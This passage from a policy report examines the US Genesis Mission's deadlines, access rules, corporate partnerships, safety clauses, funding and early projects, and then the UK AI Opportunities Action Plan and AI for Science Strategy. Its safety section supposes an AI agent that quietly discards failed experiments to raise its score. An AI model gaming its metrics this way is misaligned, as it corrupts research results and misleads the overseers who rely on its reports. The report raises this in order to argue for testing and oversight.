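| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add outside data securely | Three days later, the slides described a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting as still in preparation |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories and the standards they need | No public document settles whether the department finished the review |
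| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to show that the platform works for at least one challenge | Research teams gained access to an early version, but it is unclear whether the department declared the target met |
| One year (24 November) | Send the president a first annual report | The department published a fact sheet that day; whether the president received the full report is unclear |

The August deadline matters most because it was for a working system. In February Gil promised a "minimum viable product", the simplest version people could use, for later in the year, but FedScoop reported that the department had not decided how to demonstrate it. The department then launched the American Science Cloud and gave 342 organisations access through its first funding round, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research*. The department announced the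 first projects in July, so some teams may well have been using the platform before the deadline. Lee says researchers at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley, are already using it to speed up their work.

However, the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud* page refers to "early prototypes" of its services and describes what the platform will do "once deployed". The department probably had useful pieces running by August but not a finished platform. That may be enough to satisfy the order, which only required the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability if it had the money.

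### Who may use it

The order names several kinds of user, starting with scientists at the national laboratories. Other agencies that join the mission must use the platform for research on the mission's challenges. Students and fellows can gain access through placements at federal laboratories, and companies and universities can gain it through research agreements or as users of a laboratory's facilities. All users must pass vetting, but the order does not specify what would disqualify someone. Sokhansanj and Arnold noted in December 2025 that it also left open whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security.

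In practice, most outsiders have gained access by winning an award. By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, many of them universities. The Department of Energy says it has also held a hackathon at which more than 450 people began moving their research onto the platform. Access may also extend abroad. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. No public document makes clear whether a scientist with neither an award nor a partner in the mission can apply to use the platform.

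Gil's own ambitions are wider. He told Zhang (2026), in the interview *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, that he envisions an "Internet of Science". He and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in the journal Science, in an article McKenzie quotes, that scientists must use AI to produce results whose data, methods and code are open to public scrutiny. That openness will be hard to reconcile with a platform that spans classified systems and holds companies' private data. Some of the mission's challenges concern the nuclear stockpile, and outsiders will never be able to check that work.

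In August 2026 the department also launched an initiative to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that it was asking researchers and companies for advice. Open weights would spread the benefits far beyond the institutions with awards. But the department can vet who logs in to its platform, while it can't control who uses a model that people have already downloaded, so any check on whether the model could help someone do harm should happen before its release.

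### What companies give and get

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). It later set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring companies, universities and laboratories together. According to Wilkinson, the consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November.

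The consortium appeals to the department because it provides resources that the department would otherwise have to buy. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies that have contributed AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Most of this support is in kind. Companies also help the department build supercomputers. AMD is its partner on Lux, which is now running at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Oracle and Nvidia are its partners on two others, Equinox and Solstice.

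Companies benefit in return, partly because the programme helps them improve their AI. The American Science Cloud page invites cloud providers and other suppliers to try their technology on demanding scientific problems, work on designs with the department's researchers and turn trials into lasting products. The consortium helps members find partners and respond to funding opportunities. Its working groups cover model development, data standards, computing and robotics, so members may be able to influence technical choices and later sell products that fit them. None of this is improper, and laboratories that want good tools have to talk to the people who make them.

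How much it helps them depends on details that remain unclear. The order directed the department to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, along with policies on who owns discoveries "arising from AI-directed experiments". If a company's model proposes a new catalyst after analysing a university's data, and a robot at a national laboratory makes it, the company, the university and the laboratory could each claim a share of the patent. Federal data raise a larger issue. The order calls for scientific foundation models to be trained on the data, but no public document settles whether partners may also use the data to train their own commercial frontier models, which would make the mission a direct subsidy for frontier AI.

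When the department launched the consortium, it cited Trump's Genesis order and his January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to tED Magazine's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium*. The January order had led to the AI Action Plan. So the department presents its partnerships with AI companies as part of the administration's deregulation as well as its science policy.

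### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The term "AI" has mostly disappeared from the Department of Energy's latest documents. Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace it with "superintelligence" or "SI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The mission's home page, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), still used "AI" on 18 September. By 8 October the department was announcing awards to advance "Super Intelligence (SI)" in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), though several of the projects in that announcement still have "AI" in their names.

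AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* defines it as a technology area that includes "machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. When the department writes that SI agents are helping to design a nuclear reactor, it means ordinary AI agents. The administration still takes the term seriously. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide grounding of flights.

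### Reading the order for safety

Several clauses of the Genesis order restrict what the department and its partners may do. Nearly all are security rules, and the word "safety" does not appear in the order.

| Clause | What it requires | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 3(b) | Run the platform under classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity standards | Theft and sabotage |
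| 3(d) | Use "risk-based cybersecurity measures" when adding outside datasets | Leaks |
| 3(e) | Review robotic laboratories, including the "technical and operational standards needed" | Unspecified; the standards could cover accidents |
| 5(a) | Encourage agencies that contribute data or infrastructure to protect them | Leaks |
| 5(c)(iii) | Hold outside partners to strict rules on data access, privacy, classification and export control | Leaks and illegal transfers |
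| 5(c)(iv) | Apply the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" to users | Spies, and perhaps some people who intend harm |
| 6 | Report each year on progress, users, results and partnerships | Nothing; accidents and misuse are not on the list |

The order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, or for misbehaviour, meaning that an AI system does something its users did not ask for or hides what it did. Misbehaviour could matter even in harmless research. For example, an agent running a minerals experiment might learn to discard failed attempts because doing so raises its score. The results would then be wrong even if every user had passed vetting and no data had leaked. Security rules alone therefore cannot deliver the "trustworthy scientific output" that the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* promises.

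The order kept most of the scientific goals of FASST, the department's 2024 plan, but did not repeat the plan's commitment to AI safety research.

The order can be defended as a founding document for a research platform, since presidents rarely write laboratory procedures into such documents. The national laboratories have handled plutonium and dangerous microbes for decades. The order also requires the department to follow applicable law, and existing rules on hazardous materials cover an experiment whether a person or an AI chose it. This defence is good for dangers inside a laboratory but weaker for dangers from the models themselves, because federal regulators have no broad power over them.

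### Whether later documents add safety conditions

The department's invitation to research teams was an obvious place to add a safety condition. It offered small Phase I awards for testing an idea and larger Phase II awards for developing it. According to the March slides, the department makes a "go/no go decision" six months into a Phase I project on whether the team may compete for a Phase II award. Teams must show with numbers that AI gives their research an advantage and could lead to a transformative result.

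The department has a checkpoint where it can refuse further funding, but the slides describe it as a test of performance, with no mention of safety. One research topic is cybersecurity for scientific work that uses AI, which again concerns protection against attackers. Teams from the first round have until 17 December 2026 to propose Phase II projects, unless the department moves the date. No public document shows whether the terms of individual awards include safety tests.

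The department does some safety work. The models consortium has one team for "Safety and Security" and another for evaluating models. The American Science Cloud's design includes "telemetry and control" for AI agents, which could let staff see what an agent is doing and stop it. Outside the mission, the department develops adversarial tests, in which experts try to make AI systems help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks on the power grid. But the department does not present any of this as a test that a Genesis model must pass before researchers can use it.

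The same consortium has a team for "AI Self Improvement". According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, a 2025 budget law directed the department to create "self-improving" models for uses such as designing more efficient chips. The term can mean anything from a modest version, in which a model learns from its own simulations, to the strongest, in which AI builds better AI without people in charge. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The department's version is probably much closer to the modest one, but that would be easier to judge if the department published limits on what the team may build.

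The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) may also supply rules. This policy governs the department's own use of AI that produces text, images, code and other digital media. It covers a chatbot that helps a scientist write software. Whether it covers a model that designs proteins depends on whether a protein sequence counts as digital media.

#### Rules for biological work

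The mission comes closest to having safety conditions in biology, although these come from policies outside the mission. In December 2025 Sokhansanj and Arnold argued that new rules on DNA screening and high-risk pathogen research were more urgent because of the mission, since AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. The White House has since issued policies on both.

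These rules now reach some of the mission's projects. The October awards include one led by the University of Washington to design enzymes and another led by the University of California San Diego to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train AI models. If the enzyme team's award counts as federal life sciences funding, the team will have to buy its DNA from approved suppliers once the screening rule is fully in force. It is less clear how the rules apply to the RNA project, because the policy on high-risk research excludes most purely computational work. A team could build the database and train a model on it without coming under that policy.

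Sokhansanj and Arnold also raised a case that neither policy fully covers. A private company might take a model or dataset from the Genesis platform and do the laboratory work itself with its own money, so federal grant conditions would not apply. The department could close this gap in its model-sharing agreements, for instance by requiring partners to follow the same biosafety rules as grant holders wherever they use a Genesis model. Public documents do not settle whether the department has done this.

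#### Whether Congress will add conditions

Gil told Axios in June 2026 that the mission needed a bipartisan law to outlast political changes. In late November he was still briefing congressional committees and giving them demonstrations, according to Wilkinson. Public documents do not make clear whether the law he wants would include safety conditions. A law would make the mission harder to undo, and Congress could ask for safety tests in exchange.

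## The US Genesis Mission: money, projects and results

Because the Genesis order provided no money, officials have had to get it from existing budgets, companies and Congress. They have announced billions of dollars, but Congress has appropriated only part of that. Another part exists only in budget plans, and most of the companies' share is computing time and access to AI models rather than cash. The sums in the table probably overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

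| Sum | What it is for | What kind of money it is |
|---|---|---|
| More than $320 million (December 2025) | AI models, robotics and autonomous laboratories | Appropriated, through the 2025 tax law and the Energy Department's other budgets |
| $293 million (March 2026) | A call for research teams to work on the national challenges | The department's research funds, probably already appropriated |
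| $1.2 billion (requested in April 2026) | Supercomputers and quantum computing | Relabelled hydrogen money; both chambers of Congress refused |
| More than $5 billion (July 2026) | Contributions from more than 15 federal agencies | A mixture of existing budgets and plans for money that Congress has not voted |
| $2.5 billion (by November 2026) | Companies' support for the mission | Pledged, mostly in kind |
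| About $467.8 million (November 2026) | Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | A ceiling in a Senate draft, not yet law |

The $320 million is the oldest of these sums and the most certain. When the department awarded it, it said the money came from the tax law and the department's other appropriations for AI in science, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Congress had passed that law months before Trump signed the Genesis order, so the mission did not create this funding.

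### What the federal agencies have committed

It is much less clear what the $5 billion covers. Kratsios announced it on 22 July 2026. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. Some of these already exist. The Department of Veterans Affairs will supply health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, and NASA will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from its telescopes and spacecraft. Making existing data usable may do more for discovery than another round of grants, as the history of AlphaFold suggests, but it is not new money. The White House gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the total includes an estimated value for such contributions.

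A few agencies have announced their own funding. NSF promised $400 million over four years for 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely, $83 million for data centres and services, and $100 million to build datasets, according to Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* gives the laboratories' funding as $380 million and names the Astera Institute as a partner. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Its main project is a computing system for biosecurity at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose funding would grow from $30 million to $150 million a year.

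With the Energy Department's $293 million funding call, these sums come to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the $5 billion total. It is unclear how the other agencies make up the rest. More than a quarter of the total is planned Department of War funding for fiscal 2027, and as of late November Congress had not passed that year's appropriations for the mission.

The commitment is less of a grant programme than some accounts suggest. Most of the 278 research projects chosen in July can receive at most $750,000 each. Skinner wrote that all 278 would share up to $5 billion, which would average up to $18 million each.

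### What the companies have pledged

On 8 October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium. Nvidia pledged $1 billion over five years, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, Anthropic and Google $150 million each, AMP and Emerald AI $100 million each, and Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron $50 million each (Edwards 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). By late November Wilkinson was reporting a total of $2.5 billion. IBM's separate offer of quantum computing time, worth up to $50 million over five years, may account for part of the difference.

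These contributions are in kind. If a company values its gift at its normal prices, the gift costs the company less than the stated figure, especially if the machines would otherwise sit idle. The computing is still valuable to a laboratory that needs it, but credits cannot pay for technicians, chemicals or microscope repairs. AI-aided research increases those costs when models propose more experiments than people can run. Nvidia and AMD, which both make AI chips, account for more than 60% of the October pledge and stand to gain if scientists write software for their chips.

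The pledge was part of a White House package of more than $6 billion in commitments from agencies, companies, universities and charities. The package includes $1 billion for scientific computing and training from the state of Georgia and its universities and industry. Edwards also lists more than $310 million in private support for X-Labs, a set of federally funded research teams. It is unclear how much of the agencies' share repeats their July commitments.

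### What Congress has refused and what it may allow

In April 2026 the administration requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's Office of AI and Quantum, which the department had created a few months earlier. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that most of the request was for three supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice. The money would pay to run them and to upgrade the buildings and equipment around them, and some would go to work towards a useful quantum computer.

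The $1.2 billion would have come from money that Congress had already approved in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks for making and using hydrogen fuel. Because the administration wanted to move existing funds rather than increase federal spending, it left the amount out of the department's headline budget. According to Wilkinson, both chambers rejected the request. Lux is already running, so the department may now have to find money elsewhere for some of the machines' operating costs.

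In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that would let three of the department's offices spend up to a combined $467.8 million or so on Genesis work. This is less than 40% of what the administration requested, but the figures are not directly comparable because the request was for a single office and included quantum computing. The Senate's limit would not by itself increase the offices' budgets.

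The department and its laboratories are working under a stopgap law that holds spending at fiscal 2026 levels and expires at midnight on 11 December 2026. Congress must pass a budget or a new stopgap by then. Another stopgap would keep existing projects going, but agencies generally cannot start new programmes under one. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

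### Who won the awards

The $293 million call drew more than 5,000 applications, as Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports. The department chose 278 in July, so fewer than 6% succeeded. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) gives the split:

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
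|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 14 |

Universities lead 60% of the projects, but companies are the largest group of participants. Wilkinson noted that the department required large teams to include an industry partner and encouraged small teams to find one. Researchers without an industry partner could therefore apply only for small awards.

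The call's Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department had allocated $250 million by July, according to FedScoop. One nuclear project received $60 million, which is almost a quarter of the total and four times the normal maximum. The remaining $190 million averages about $690,000 across the other 277 projects, which fits the report that nearly all of them were in Phase I.

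In October the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million, and six more in Phase I. This brought the total to more than $410 million, well above the $293 million in the call. It isn't clear where the extra money came from. The October figure may include money that Congress has not yet appropriated for the later years of three-year projects.

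The project counts also differ by one. The July and October announcements total 296 projects, but the department reports 297 for the first year. It may have added a project between the two announcements. Double counting cannot explain the difference, because counting a project twice would put the true total below 296.

In the July announcement, the department also cautioned that it had selected the projects only for negotiation and could still withdraw an offer for any reason before issuing the money. Some of the 278 competition winners may therefore never have received a grant.

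### What three of the projects are trying to do

#### A digital twin of a fusion machine

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads an October project to build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. SPARC is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that the nuclei of its atoms fuse and release energy. The gas, called plasma, can become unstable in thousandths of a second and damage the chamber's walls. Operators want to know in advance which settings will keep it stable, but detailed simulations are slow even on a supercomputer.

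A digital twin is a computer model of one particular machine that engineers keep correcting with measurements from the real thing. For a tokamak, it would typically work like this:

1. Physicists run many slow, detailed simulations of the plasma under different settings.
2. They train an AI model to reproduce the results in a fraction of the time.
3. Operators try out a planned experiment on the fast model and adjust the magnets or the heating until the predicted plasma stays stable.
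4. They run the experiment, compare the measurements with the prediction, and use the difference to correct the model.

The last step is the hardest early on. Until SPARC has run for some time, its twin has to be trained on simulations and data from other machines, and it could be wrong in the conditions that make SPARC new. A Princeton project from the July round may help. MeriTalk describes it as an AI model for fusion that combines several kinds of data from several devices, which should make it easier to apply to a new one. If the SPARC twin works, it could save the company many failed experiments. But the power station that the company hopes to build afterwards will also need materials that survive years of radiation, and a twin of the plasma can't speed up the testing of those materials much.

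#### More RNA structures for AI to learn from

The RNA project led by the University of California San Diego is meant to give AI models five times as many RNA structures to learn from. RNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical letters, best known for carrying instructions from DNA to the parts of a cell that make proteins. The chain also folds back on itself because some letters attract each other. A stretch of the chain can pair with a matching stretch further along, forming a stem with a loop at the end. This shape affects how long the RNA lasts in the cell and how much protein the cell makes from it.

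Predicting that shape from the sequence resembles the problem AlphaFold solved for proteins, but scientists have measured far fewer RNA structures. An AI model trained on few structures tends to do well on molecules like those it has seen and badly on others. Five times as many examples should help, particularly if the team chooses unfamiliar kinds of RNA instead of more versions of common ones. The department hopes the trained models will help biologists engineer hardier crops and useful microbes.

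The narrow version of the acceleration rationale best supports projects like this one, because they produce data that any laboratory could use. Outsiders can also easily check the results at the end by counting the structures and testing whether a model trained on the larger database predicts new ones more accurately. Better crops are much less certain, because a breeder who knows the shape of an RNA molecule still has to find out which change to it would help a plant survive a drought, and then grow the plant.

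#### Cheaper and faster nuclear reactors

Idaho National Laboratory leads the $60 million Prometheus project. Prometheus aims to use AI to halve the time needed to develop a reactor and the cost of operating one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

Paperwork is part of the delay in building a reactor, because a developer must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in long technical documents that the design is safe. The department has already worked with two national laboratories, Microsoft and a company called Everstar to convert a safety analysis into a document needed for licensing using AI, according to RedState (2026), a conservative opinion site. This is a sensible use of a language model because it mostly involves reordering and reformatting existing facts, and an engineer can compare the result with the original.

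Halving the whole development time would require much more. Someone still has to do the slower work of testing fuel, pouring concrete and answering the regulator's questions. A July project at Los Alamos National Laboratory aims to have an autonomous system run the repeated test cycles that show whether a new nuclear fuel is fit for use. If that works, it might save more time than producing documents faster would, but some effects of radiation on fuel appear only after long exposure.

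### Results so far

The mission's scientific achievements so far are modest, and none compares with AlphaFold. They include the converted nuclear document and the metals that Pacific Northwest recovered with its own software. According to its news list, the department has also released public software with guidance for scientists who want to build and evaluate AI systems. Most of the rest is infrastructure, such as the early version of the shared platform.

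It would be unfair to expect more after one year. The Phase I projects chosen in July run for nine months, so even a team that started at once would not finish until late April 2027. The Phase II projects continue until 2029. The December 2025 awards have had longer, but they paid mainly for tools that other scientists will use later.

The promises, however, are very large. The DOE Office of Science's *2026 Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) suggests that digital twins and similar tools could speed up the industrial production of biofuels and other biological products "by orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. Nobody will be able to tell whether the mission has met its target of doubling productivity unless the department publishes its measure of productivity and the starting figure.

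IFP, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about the mission's first 26 challenges. It wants the department to set goals clear enough for outsiders to measure progress, and it thinks Congress should then provide the extra money and hold the department to the results. This seems reasonable for both sides. Gil needs to persuade legislators who have already refused one large request, and a target such as "five times as many RNA structures" is a better argument for a second request than a general promise of faster discovery.

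### Is the mission taking money from other research?

Kratsios and Gil seem to have given conflicting accounts of where the money comes from. On the day the $5 billion was announced, Kratsios told the House science committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In November, according to Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

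Both men could be right, because Gil was answering for one part of the Energy Department while Kratsios was describing the whole government. "Diverting" is also ambiguous. It could mean taking money that Congress voted for nuclear physics and spending it on an AI platform, or it could mean that the managers of a physics programme give this year's grants to proposals that use AI and turn down others they would once have funded. The second practice is legal and common, and an official might not call it diversion, but a physicist who lost a grant that way probably would.

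There is good evidence that the department wants the second kind of shift. Its 2027 budget request proposed to consolidate several core programmes in mathematics and computing to "allow for increased investments" in supercomputers, quantum science and AI. It also proposed to cut funding for Earth and environmental modelling by 76% and direct much of the rest towards AI and the Genesis Mission. The October awards also came through the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. Unless that office received extra money for the awards, they left less for other projects.

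The amounts are fairly small so far. Awards from the call total a little over $410 million, spread over up to three years, while the Office of Science spends about $8.2 billion a year. Even if the full amount had come out of other research in a single year, it would have been about 5% of the office's budget. The administration's requested cuts for 2027 are much larger.

| Funder or division | Proposed change for 2027 |
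|---|---|
| NSF | Down 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion |
| Energy Department's Office of Science, in total | Down 13%, to $7.14 billion |
| Biological and environmental research | Down 54% |
| Basic energy sciences, including chemistry and materials | Down 20% |
| High-energy physics and nuclear physics | Down 9% each |
| Fusion energy | Down 6%, although research within it would rise 7% |
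| Advanced computing research | Down 1% |
| Isotopes | Down 1% |

All rows but the first come from Zhang's April article. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) gives the figures for NSF. The proposed cut to NSF alone is $4.8 billion in one year, almost as much as the $5 billion that all the agencies have committed to Genesis over more than one year, partly from NSF's own budget.

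These are requests, and Congress has been reluctant to grant them. The administration asked for a 14% cut to the Office of Science for 2026, but the office's budget stayed at about $8.2 billion. NSF's budget also held steady at about $8.8 billion in 2025 and 2026. Kratsios presumably based his prediction that research funding would fall on the president's request, which Congress may reject again.

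An agency can still spend less than Congress gives it. At the July hearing, committee members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration was holding up, and about large gaps between planned and actual spending in 2026. He said he did not know the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, has welcomed the Genesis Mission but warned that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists".

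The effect on researchers is harder to measure. The AAU, an association of research universities, has circulated an estimate that the proposed Energy Department cuts would leave the United States with more than 5,000 fewer researchers. The AAU's members would lose money from the cuts, but the estimate draws on the department's own budget documents. Liu's example is weaker because it predates the current administration. Since 2024, a computer science department at the University of North Carolina has limited itself to three new graduate research scholars for lack of funds.

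When the department created its new AI office in late 2025, Cho reported that scientists feared officials would build it from parts of the Office of Science and let the rest shrink. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one observer said. By April the department had announced no plan to move any programmes, and Congress's refusal of the $1.2 billion has since kept the new office from growing as planned.

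The administration could argue that shared data and computers help every field, so money moved to them still benefits chemistry and biology. This is partly right, because a chemist may achieve more with a smaller grant if an AI agent can find a separation method in days instead of months. But models also need measurements to learn from, and the same budget request would reduce the supply. It would close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which collects observations of clouds and sunlight, and end most of the department's work on managing environmental data. Preparing data for the mission is already slow, so these look like poor places to save money.

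Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, told Liu that the $293 million call was "a good thing to do" but no substitute for NSF. He noted that NSF had funded decades of the research that led to modern AI, and he expects future advances to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists. An NSF representative responded that its work and the Energy Department's are complementary. They are, but that does not help much if NSF loses more than half its budget.

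Congress could prevent most of the conflict by funding Genesis in addition to existing research. The Senate's draft would do this only if the three offices' budgets rose along with the ceiling. If the budgets stay flat, any Genesis work beyond what the offices already fund, up to the $467.8 million ceiling, will have to replace other work.

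## The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and AI for Science Strategy

British policy on AI for science grew out of a plan for the economy. Soon after Labour won the 2024 election, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford how the country could make the most of AI. Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) made 50 recommendations, and the government committed to all of them, according to The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*. Ministers then published an *AI for Science Strategy* in November 2025, four days before Trump signed the Genesis order, and announced a large package for AI security in October 2026. Britain now funds both faster science and AI safety, but it is much less clear that scientists have to meet any AI safety requirement to get the money.

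### The case for growth

Clifford calls public investment in AI an "asymmetric bet" because he thinks investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Britain will still benefit from the computers, data and training it has paid for if AI progress slows, but if progress continues, a country with no stake in advanced AI will have little say in how others use it.

This is a good argument for buying a supercomputer, which scientists can use whatever happens to frontier AI. It is weaker as an argument for helping companies build more capable models, because his comparison includes only wasted money as a risk of investing too much. He discusses the harm that the models might do separately, in his chapter on regulation.

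The economic forecast behind the plan is also optimistic. Clifford wrote that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, a figure he took from a report on Google's impact in the UK. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reaches the same figure, but only for the mid-2030s. It starts from an OECD estimate that AI could raise growth in labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. At the top of that range, the economy would be about £400 billion larger after ten years. The same calculation gives roughly £120 billion at the bottom of the range.

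Science is one of several bets in the plan, alongside robotics and better public services. Clifford supports the bet on science with an estimate that AlphaFold has saved 400 million years of researchers' time. That works out at about two years for each of the 200 million or so proteins in AlphaFold's database. But biologists had measured fewer than 173,000 structures in the half-century before AlphaFold, so they would never have measured most of the others. The estimate shows how much less work it takes to predict a structure than to measure one, but it can't be used to work out how much sooner anyone made a discovery.

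### Compute, data and a sovereign AI unit

Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He estimated that, because hardware keeps improving, a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 will buy eight times as much computing, so spending would have to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level.

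But he also assumed that the need for compute would keep quadrupling every year. At that rate it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and a twentyfold expansion would cover little more than two years of that growth. A public system of this size can train good scientific foundation models, but it will fall further behind the companies that build frontier AI. He advised the government to concentrate its computing time on a few important projects, because spreading it thinly would achieve little.

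The AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended that the government open at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers and decide what new data to collect, as well as releasing existing data. It also suggested offering data and computing time together to attract scientists and start-ups to Britain.

The most ambitious recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI. Clifford argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. The unit would invest in these companies, find them computers and data, and help them recruit from abroad. In exchange, the state would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. This is the broad version of the acceleration rationale, but its main aim is national power, and science is one route to it.

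An exchange like this could include a safety condition. For instance, the unit could refuse to invest in a company that would not let public experts test its models. Clifford thought public money should buy influence, though he did not propose this condition. The unit would not need a new law to ask for it.

### What the plan says about safety and regulation

Clifford wanted to preserve Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to regulation. He asked for regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI to grow, including figures such as how long they took to decide on licences, but not on the harm they had prevented. If regulators still proved too cautious, he suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could license trials of AI products that a sector's normal rules would block, and it would accept liability for the risks.

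He treated frontier models separately. He recommended that the government keep funding the AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests them, and quickly clarify how it would regulate them. He also said that any new rules should preserve the trust the institute had built with AI companies. That trust matters a great deal while companies can refuse a test. His advice would be less relevant if a new law gave the institute a right to see their models, because it would then depend less on their trust.

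### What the government has delivered

In its January 2026 progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. The count covers steps taken by officials, some of which come long before any benefit. For example, the government has designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres are supposed to get planning permission and electricity more quickly. It credits the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but still lists moving them "from designation to delivery" as work to be done.

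Progress on data and computing is easier to see. The Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in July 2025. The government has put more than £100 million into a National Data Library. With the Wellcome charity, it has also committed up to £600 million to a service that will give researchers a single point of access to health records. The government has begun consulting on an AI Growth Lab, where companies could try out products under supervision even if current regulation hinders them. This is close to Clifford's idea of licensed trials.

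### The AI for Science Strategy

The UK government's science strategy has two objectives. The first is to build up "AI-driven science", meaning autonomous laboratories and general-purpose AI tools that do research. The second is to keep Britain among the world's scientific leaders as AI changes how researchers work. The two ministers who signed it, Kanishka Narayan and Lord Vallance, warn that slow countries could be "leapfrogged". The strategy calls on Britain to follow the United States, the EU and others, and treats their programmes as a reason to move quickly.

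The strategy contains 15 actions and concentrates on five fields: engineering biology (the design of cells and their parts for practical uses), fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies.

| Part | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven science | 1–2 | Invite bids to build autonomous laboratories; study how AI changes research methods |
| Data | 3–6 | Keep all useful data from public research facilities by 2030; collect the results of failed experiments |
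| Compute | 7–8 | Give scientists large blocks of supercomputer time; use idle university machines for simulations |
| People and culture | 9–14 | Start training at least 1,000 doctoral researchers in AI and science; improve technicians' careers; set shared tests for scientific AI |
| Missions | 15 | Choose a few more missions in 2026, to follow one on drug discovery |

Most of these actions fit the narrow version of the acceleration rationale. Ministers chose mainly to generate new datasets, because scientists can design them for the problem they are studying. They made exceptions for records that nobody could produce again, such as decades of measurements from British fusion experiments.

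The government planned three to five pilots to collect the results of failed experiments, and hoped to persuade drug companies to share theirs. Chemists usually publish the reactions that worked. A model trained only on successes has little basis for predicting which reactions will fail, so it will tend to recommend too many of them.

Some of the new data may also serve American programmes. One objective of the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed shortly before the strategy came out, is to develop shared scientific datasets.

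#### How scientists get computing time

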